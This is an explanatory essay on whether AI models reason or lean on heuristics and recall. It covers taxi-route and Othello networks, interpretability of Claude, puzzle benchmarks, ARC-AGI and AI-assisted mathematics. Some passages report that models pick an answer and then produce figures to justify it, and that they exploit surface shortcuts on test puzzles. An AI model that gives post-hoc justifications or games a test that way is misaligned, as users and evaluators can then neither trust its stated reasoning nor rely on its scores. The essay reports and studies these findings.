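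One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with noise added to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. On journeys they hadn't seen in training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal from start to finish. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned the map. If two routes lead to the same corner on the way to the same destination, a network that has learned the map should treat the same onward directions as legal after either route. A perfect map would score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on wandering routes scored 0.50.

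Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the directions implied, keeping to real streets wherever they could. The map from the network trained on wandering had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

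To test whether a bad map matters, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, there was a 1% chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. They repeated the test with more frequent detours. Mims's description of the experiment, that the team blocked 1% of the roads, is slightly inaccurate.

| Training routes | Legal routes, no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
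|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes used in training averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of diversion at each turn would affect roughly a third of journeys of that length. The share of legal routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single wrong turn was probably enough to make that network fail most of the time.

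The performance of the network trained on wandering barely fell, even though its implied map was the one with the flyovers. Mims took this research as a sign of something "fundamentally limiting" about the architecture of today's AI, but all three networks used the same basic architecture. The noisy-route network even had the same number of parameters as the one trained on wandering, 1.5 billion, although it trained on about a third as many routes. The most likely explanation is the kind of route each network learned from, because a network trained only on efficient journeys has no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

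The researchers found a similar gap in finished language models, which they tested with puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

### Board positions in a network trained on game moves

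The best-known evidence that networks learn world models comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white tiles on an 8-by-8 board and capture the opponent's tiles by surrounding them. Mitchell describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called OthelloGPT in 2022 on 20 million computer-generated games of legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, with no indication that there was a board. The network learned to continue the lists with legal moves almost perfectly.

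Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were about 98% accurate. Mitchell wasn't persuaded, because these probes were powerful enough that they could have computed the board from a record of the moves. Neel Nanda and collaborators then reached 99.5% with much simpler probes, by classifying each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When they altered the activity that encoded the board, the network's moves changed to suit the new position. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove this result and failed.

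In 2024 a group of students studied how OthelloGPT works out the position and found many small rules. One neuron, for example, follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". Some rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right position. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's circles. She argues that such a network couldn't easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board, whereas a person who understood the game could.

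OthelloGPT chooses moves using a representation of the board, and a patchwork of rules keeps that representation up to date, so world models and heuristics are less opposed here than the debate suggests. The patchwork also holds up fairly well within the ordinary game. Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on Othello networks, as they had forced detours on the taxi networks. A network trained on computer-generated games still played by the rules almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games, like shortest routes, leave out most of the unusual positions a network needs in training.

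### Steps and plans inside Claude

OthelloGPT is a small network trained only to predict moves in the game Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the network out of "features", units that often stand for one recognisable idea, and traced which features influenced which. To check each finding, they suppressed or inserted features in the real model and watched how its output changed.

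This is the research behind the example of 36 + 59, in which the model combined a rough size with an exact last digit. The last digit came from a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, something like an entry in an addition table. The model had memorised that entry, as most people have, but also used it where no sum was written. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped it predict the year 1995, because volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

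The model also reached some answers through intermediate steps. It completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin and worked alongside the two steps.

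Their most surprising example was a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line, which it then wrote to lead up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a new final word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Training on the next token had produced a network that prepares a word several tokens in advance.

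The researchers call these cases existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts, and they published the successes. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. So structured steps occur in a commercial language model, but nobody can tell from this study how much of the model's behaviour depends on them. Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, studied one narrow task systematically.

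### Larger models and reasoning models

If rules of thumb are mainly a weakness of small models, larger models should rely on them less. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* by asking models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the two lengths separately, to check whether its choice matched its own figures. The choices often didn't match, and the models would have answered more accurately by following their figures.

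Models tended to choose using three superficial cues, favouring the more famous item, the one in a particular position in the question, or the one whose name often appears near words like "longest". For the smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their figures, especially when the figures were accurate or far apart. Some smaller models had more accurate figures than much larger ones, but made worse choices because they didn't use those figures. The larger models therefore benefited more from using the facts they had than from knowing more facts.

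When Lehmann and colleagues let one family of models write out their reasoning first, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. But their choices still didn't always match the figures. Often, a model seemed to settle on an answer before it recalled any numbers, and then produced numbers to justify it.

Other evidence suggests that models become more abstract with size. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But size made less difference in arithmetic, where Nikankin and colleagues got similar results from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

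The most direct test for reinforcement learning is in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026). Dalton compared copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at three stages of its later training, the last of which was reinforcement learning. The model had to add numbers of two, four or six digits. A schoolbook method has to track carries, such as the 1 carried from 6 + 9, so Dalton looked for them both inside the network and in its written working.

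Probes could read the carries from the network's activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but changing that activity didn't reliably change the carries. On 64 test pairs, one method of altering the activity produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the earliest copy and 12.5% in the final one, and another method never worked in the final model. Dalton therefore couldn't show that the model used the carry information as an adding algorithm would.

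The written working changed more clearly. Dalton gave one copy's working to the others before asking them for the answer. All three copies did better with working from the final model, so reinforcement learning had made the working more useful. Dalton notes that nobody is known to have established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm, and that such models probably use a mixture of abstract reasoning, memorisation and heuristics.

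Specialists still disagree even about how language models add numbers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists some studies that find heuristics and others that find more orderly pathways for separate digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes instead that models track carries as a continuous quantity and round it imperfectly, so errors would come from bad rounding rather than a missing rule.

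### What a bag of heuristics predicts

A network that relies on a bag of heuristics should do well on familiar cases, fail abruptly on unfamiliar ones, and need a great deal of data. The taxi networks fit the first and last predictions. The one trained on random routes used 4.7 billion tokens, nearly half a million for every stretch of street on the map. Fewer might have been enough, since the researchers didn't look for the minimum, but a new taxi driver needs far less data than that.

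The prediction that rules of thumb are brittle is only partly right. Networks trained on efficient routes or expert games broke down after a few surprises, while those trained on more varied data coped well, even though one had an impossible map and the other relied on a patchwork of local rules. Rules of thumb can therefore be robust when developers can supply enough varied examples. The sceptic's argument is now narrower but harder to dismiss, because it concerns situations where varied examples don't exist, such as a new scientific problem or the unwritten habits of a particular workplace.

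A model can fail an altered problem while trying a new technique, so a low score doesn't prove that it mechanically repeated an old one. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared the techniques in six models' written solutions to mathematics problems and to simple and hard alterations of them. The models scored lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones, but they also departed further from the techniques they had used on the original problems.

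Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics too. She suggests that our limited memory and energy force us to find compact explanations, because we can't learn as many separate rules as a large network can. If so, developers might get language models to form more abstract models by constraining them.

The arithmetic study may also be weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026. Nikankin and colleagues deliberately used models that had gone through only the first stage of training, and made them answer in one token. A person who has to answer 226 − 68 instantly also relies on a rough size and a last digit, and uses a proper method only when given time and paper. Reasoning models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, much as a person does on paper.

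Rules of thumb can also achieve more when a network writes down its steps. A network that has memorised the hundred one-digit sums can add numbers of any length, provided it writes down each digit and carry and reads them back correctly. The general method is then in the written text, and the network needs to be reliable only at small steps. The model Dalton studied couldn't yet do this dependably. On six-digit sums, it often kept writing without reaching an answer.

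## Tests that try to separate recall from problem solving

Outside researchers can't read the numbers inside most of the strongest commercial models, so they can't search them for rules of thumb. They can still test the models on problems that a stored answer wouldn't solve.

One way to separate recall from problem solving is to change the surface details of a familiar problem. A pupil who has only memorised that a train covering 120 miles in 2 hours travels at 60 miles an hour won't be able to work out the speed of a ship that covers 91 miles in 7 hours. A tester can also keep the rules and raise the difficulty, because books and websites contain many worked solutions to small cases and few to large ones. Or the tester can invent a game with new rules, so that nobody has written down how to win it.

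Sometimes a new exam is enough to test for recall. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school pupils. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower, possibly because their training text included the 2024 problems.

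Failures on such tests are hard to interpret, though, because altering a problem to prevent recall may also make it much longer or even impossible to solve. Critics made both complaints about the main experiment in the same paper, which Apple researchers carried out.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 8 disks need 255. In Checker Jumping, rows of red and blue checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat,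 and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move. They also compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without writing out long reasoning first. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

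As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more and more before answering. They began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. If so, a model's success depended more on how often a puzzle appeared in its training data than on how hard the puzzle was. They couldn't check this because they didn't know what the models had been trained on.

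### Objections and replies

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a follow-up post in which Lawsen says he meant the comment as "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when people took it for ordinary research. Kellogg adds that the comment still identified real problems with the Apple paper, so its points should be judged on their merits.

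Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves no room for solutions beyond 12 or 13 disks. He also cites an answer in which a model described the pattern and then stopped, to avoid making the list too long. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made illegal moves long before the end. With 8 disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255. Cutting an answer short to save space would not explain an illegal move.

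Lawsen is right that River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. The original study counted failures on these impossible cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. He took this as evidence that the models understood the puzzle, but it is weak evidence because the program is a short textbook exercise that a model could write from memory. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The result does show that a model can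 produce the right method and still fail to carry it out move by move, which is a different weakness from the one the Apple paper's title suggests.

Other critics blamed chance. A language model usually picks each token at random, favouring more likely tokens, so a long answer has many chances for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at "temperature zero", which makes it always pick the most likely token. It still collapsed, at 8 disks. With random picks it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsing at 9.

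#### A second attempt with a newer model

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position already reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from 4 disks onwards, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without finishing.

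In River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are easy despite their size, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips without separating any actor from their agent. The model did worst on a much harder puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three. Since Gemini could write out nearly 200 correct moves in a row for the easy version, length alone probably doesn't explain its trouble with 255 moves.

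Gemini also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move puzzle that most of the models in Apple's study had failed to solve. A limit that looked fundamental in one group of models was absent from another model of the same year. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he spoke of the experiments as still needing to be revisited. Until someone does that, the Apple study is evidence only about models from 2025.

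### How small errors compound

Performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. As in the fifty-step tasks mentioned earlier, the chances of getting each step right multiply. If errors are independent and each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting all n moves right is pⁿ. A model with 99% accuracy per move will complete all 255 moves correctly about 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed about 77% of the time.

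| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

In the 99% column, adding a few disks takes a model from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. The temperature-zero runs don't rule out this explanation, because a model that always picks its most likely token can still be wrong at one position in every hundred.

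A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, however. If the first error comes at around move 40, the error rate is roughly 1 in 40, and a model would complete the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved that puzzle. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, even though the rule for choosing them stayed the same.

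*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) examined where errors occur. The study gave models the best strategy for a puzzle and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare throughout. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 disks. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most errors of this kind.

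In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost error-free, but o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time on large boards. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer doesn't help with those moves, because the most common answer is wrong. Different models got different moves wrong, so the difficulty came more from the models than from the puzzle. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models plan eight moves ahead and compared overlapping plans, o4-mini could solve boards with 13 checkers a side, up from 11.

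The models seem to have learned an approximate version of the rule, with gaps, much like the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B. A system that applied the rule exactly would have no such weak spots, and one that had only stored solutions would be unlikely to get nearly every other position right on a board with hundreds of steps. The gaps matter to someone who wants an AI system to carry out a month's work, whatever we call what the models have learned.

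### Puzzles with unknown rules

Making a known puzzle longer tests how reliably a model follows a rule, while the ARC-AGI tests check whether it can find one. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs skills it already has. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, describes the series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

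| Version | What the solver gets | What it tests | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change | Working out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples | About 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same kind of grids | Combining several rules, applying them in order and interpreting symbols | About 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A simple game without instructions | Exploring, working out the rules and the goal, and planning | Mostly a few minutes |

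Each puzzle is different and most of the test puzzles are secret, so a model can't have stored the answers. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. Models trained only to predict text still do poorly on it. Language models first made large gains with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out reasoning before answering. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed several models at 98.5% on the first version, and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the second.

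The foundation itself doubts that these scores mean as much as they once would have. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A new puzzle will then resemble ones the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given puzzles as grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, though this doesn't show how much the material helped.

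#### The interactive games

The third version was meant to prevent this. A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few buttons, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the buttons do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, such as keys. The designers treated two games as too alike if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that levels after the first couldn't be won by luck. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

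People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way. A second harness, which lets a model keep its hidden working between moves, gives far higher scores, so only scores from the same harness can be compared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that 62.7% should be compared with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

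Scores have since risen further. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan about results the foundation released on 4 December, reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

In its notes, Astra wrote down where objects were, what each control did, and the order of the moves it planned, using a compressed notation it made up for each game. These notes recorded facts about a game it had just encountered, so at least that part of its play wasn't recall. This would have been hard to predict on the view that models only retrieve stored solutions.

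Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The older versions had a similar weakness, and some example games are public. Among the smaller models on ARC Prize's list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on the first version, 78.1% on the second and 5.8% on the third. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6%. The gap could come from practice on grid puzzles, since one might expect a general ability to find new rules to carry over better to the games. But the games also demand long exploration and good notes, which could explain the gap instead.

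ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, unlike most jobs. The foundation is planning a fourth version of the test for early 2027, which Faisal says will require new ideas.

### Right answers by shortcut

A high score can mislead even when the puzzles are new. Quanta Magazine reports that Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a carefully designed set of visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

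For example, a set of puzzles might require the solver to always keep the largest shape. If the designer happened to give the largest shape the colour with the highest code number each time, a solver that kept the shape with the highest number would also get full marks. It would fail as soon as someone changed the colours. Since both rules give the same score on the original puzzles, a tester has to ask which rule the solver used or add puzzles on which the rules give different answers.

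The finding weakens the case that good scores on such puzzles show human-like abstraction. It doesn't support the idea that models recite stored answers, because a shortcut that works on a new puzzle is also a generalisation, though not the intended one. People take shortcuts in exams too. The designer wanted a rule that would keep working in different circumstances, and a single test score is a poor measure of that.

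### New mathematics

An unsolved problem has no known solution to recall. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. For four points, the answer is five of the six possible pairs, with the points at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. The hard part is finding how this number grows when n is large.

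According to Quanta Magazine, the model produced its solution in a single attempt. Bubeck indicated that it reasoned in writing, without using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. OpenAI published a summary of the reasoning that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help. The magazine reports the problem as solved but doesn't explain how mathematicians checked the proof. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts the result and told the magazine, "We are in wondrous times," although he is sceptical of most claims about AI reasoning.

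Other results need sorting by how well anyone has checked them.

| Result | Basis for accepting it |
|---|---|
| Unit distance problem, OpenAI, May 2026 | Reported as solved by Quanta Magazine, and accepted by a prominent sceptic |
| Proofs by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus | Lean checks the steps |
| Cycle double cover conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own statement |
| Forced Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI | A reported proof, which ARC Prize's organisers mention |
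| Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge working with Claude | A reported proof, which ARC Prize's organisers mention |

The claim about the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, appears in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The last two claims come from Faisal's article, which cites no independent check of either. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, has been open since 1859, and many people have wrongly believed they had proved it. These proofs shouldn't count as evidence about what AI can do until specialists confirm them.

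Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, although people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. It doesn't show whether the proof is original. Quanta reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to "rediscover or improve" solutions to 67 problems. The rediscovered solutions might have been in the training data, but the improved ones can't have been there in full.

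One confirmed solution to an open problem is enough to refute the strongest version of the first premise, that AI can only repeat what it has stored. To judge how often a model can solve such problems, we would also need to know how many the developers tried and how many the model failed to solve. A proof can also combine familiar techniques in a way nobody had thought of. Much of human mathematics works that way, but a sceptic could still consider the combining a kind of recall.

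### Approximate retrieval or reasoning?

One such sceptic, Kambhampati, told Quanta Magazine his working hypothesis, that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". He thinks they have absorbed enormous numbers of written solutions and combine pieces that resemble what the problem needs. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. In his view, the steps a model writes make a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, but they don't describe a process of thought.

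Kambhampati can point to experiments in which the content of a model's reasoning steps hardly mattered. His laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a right answer. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable steps. Kambhampati's account would also explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, so developers can generate large amounts of practice material.

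Bubeck believes OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". He also thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining it away.

The experiments on written steps show that the text can be a poor record of what the network computes, but they don't settle this disagreement, because the network could be doing either sound reasoning or crude retrieval. People also give inaccurate accounts of how they solved a problem. Solving an open problem doesn't settle the disagreement either, since Kambhampati accepts the unit distance proof and still holds his hypothesis.

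If "approximate" covers every recombination of known pieces, no result could refute his hypothesis, and it would describe mathematicians as well as machines. A testable version would predict that a model's success depends on how closely a problem resembles its training data. Researchers could check this with a model whose training text is public, using pairs of problems that need the same steps but differ in how many similar examples the text contains. If the model solves the rarer problems much less often, retrieval is the better explanation. If it does equally well on both and gets worse only as problems require more steps, that favours reasoning. Apple's comparison of the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing hints at the first outcome, but the two puzzles differ in more than their popularity.

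Another test would teach a model an invented procedure and check whether the model could apply it to cases of any size. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory found results similar to Apple's, argues that the important thing is to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. The models of 2025 did badly on this measure. To repeat the test properly on current models, researchers would need to prevent them from using code, because a model can write a short program that follows the procedure perfectly.

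Researchers could also change a single step in a model's reasoning and see whether the later steps and the answer change as logic requires. If the reasoning only helps the model recall a memorised answer, the answer should often stay the same. That experiment requires the original text of the reasoning, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish for their models.

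## The case that the brain is a collection of specialised systems

The sceptic's second premise is that human intelligence comes from many systems, which evolved to solve different problems. The modern debate about this began in 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor described a kind of mental part he called a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine features he listed.

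| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles one narrow kind of input, such as faces or sentences |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to |
| Limited central access | The person can't observe its intermediate steps |
| Speed | It finishes within about half a second |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind |
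| Shallow outputs | It produces simple results, such as "dog", rather than theoretical ones, such as "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuitry in the brain |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can remove it and leave other abilities intact |
| Characteristic development | It matures on much the same schedule in all children |

A module has most of these features to some degree, and Fodor considered encapsulation the most important. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the system that judges length by eye evidently can't use what the person knows.

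Fodor thought that perception and language were modular, but that deciding what to believe was not, because any fact might turn out to matter to any other. Someone wondering whether the neighbours are away might consider the post piling up at the door, the school holidays and a remark about cheap flights. A module sealed off from other knowledge couldn't bring all of this together. Fodor therefore saw the mind as a set of specialised systems around a general one. He was pessimistic about understanding the general system, because he believed that the more widely a mental process draws on other knowledge, the less anybody understands it. This is also a reason to doubt that AGI is near, but it differs from the four-premise argument because the missing part would be one general system instead of many specialised ones.

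### Why evolution might favour specialists

Evolutionary psychologists argued that the core is made of modules too. Dan Sperber named this view "massive modularity" in 1994, and his *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) calls it an "extremist thesis". The best-known argument for it, in *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994), starts from the observation that different problems need different solutions. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. It couldn't work out which to do from a single call for "danger".

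Cosmides and Tooby go further and argue that a mind with only general methods could not have kept our ancestors alive, because it would have had no single measure of success to learn from. A lesson from one part of life would have misled it in another. For example, avoiding sex with relatives helps a person leave healthy descendants, but avoiding relatives altogether makes that harder.

Some lessons also take many generations to show. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when

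C < rB,

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely they are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). A favour with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 is worth doing for a brother, since 1 is less than 1.5, but not for a cousin, since 1 is more than 0.375. A girl can't learn this rule by watching what happens. Nor can she trust her family to teach it, because her brother's genes gain from the favour whenever B is more than half of C, and her mother's whenever B is more than C. Natural selection can still produce the rule, because over thousands of generations people who behave roughly in line with it leave more descendants.

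Their last reason is combinatorial explosion. Someone choosing among ten actions at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. A specialised system can ignore nearly all of these sequences, but a system with no built-in way to tell which are relevant would have to consider every one.

These arguments work best against the view that the mind contains only general methods. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, as long as specialised ones surround them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a system can have access to everything it knows without examining all of it. It also says that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as a large set of separate devices. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively suggests that several related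 evolutionary pressures could together produce a fairly general mechanism.

People also do many things they didn't evolve to do. Cosmides and Tooby mention chess, programming and college statistics, and say that people tackle them with an improvised mixture of mechanisms and mostly do them badly. But some people do them well, and a programmer faces as many possible next steps as a hunter. Most people define AGI largely in terms of such recent skills. A machine that does the work of a lawyer or a chemist doesn't need a system for avoiding incest, so a list of the brain's evolved specialisms would be a poor guide to what engineers still have to build.

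#### Tooby's iron law

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, applied the argument to AI. His law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that nobody will find a master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence won't appear just because computers get bigger. Engineers would instead have to combine many "idiot savants", each brilliant in one area, and give them common formats for sharing information and rules for which program takes over when. Tooby had experienced how hard this last part is when he was stuck halfway up a cliff, terrified of falling but needing to climb on to reach safety.

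The prediction about size now looks wrong, since scaling up one training method has produced models that translate, program and prove theorems. The law itself may still be true, because it applies to programs, and one large network could contain many of them. Tooby's essay gives no reason why people would have to write each program by hand.

### Catching cheats with four cards

As evidence, supporters of massive modularity most often cite a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that 5 of the first 128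 students Wason tested got this right. Almost half chose A and 4.

People do far better when the rule is a bargain, such as "If you drive my car, you have to fill up afterwards." The cards to check are the ones for the person who drove and the person who didn't fill up. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys, 2013) puts the usual success rate at 65% to 80% for such rules, compared with about 10% for the standard version.

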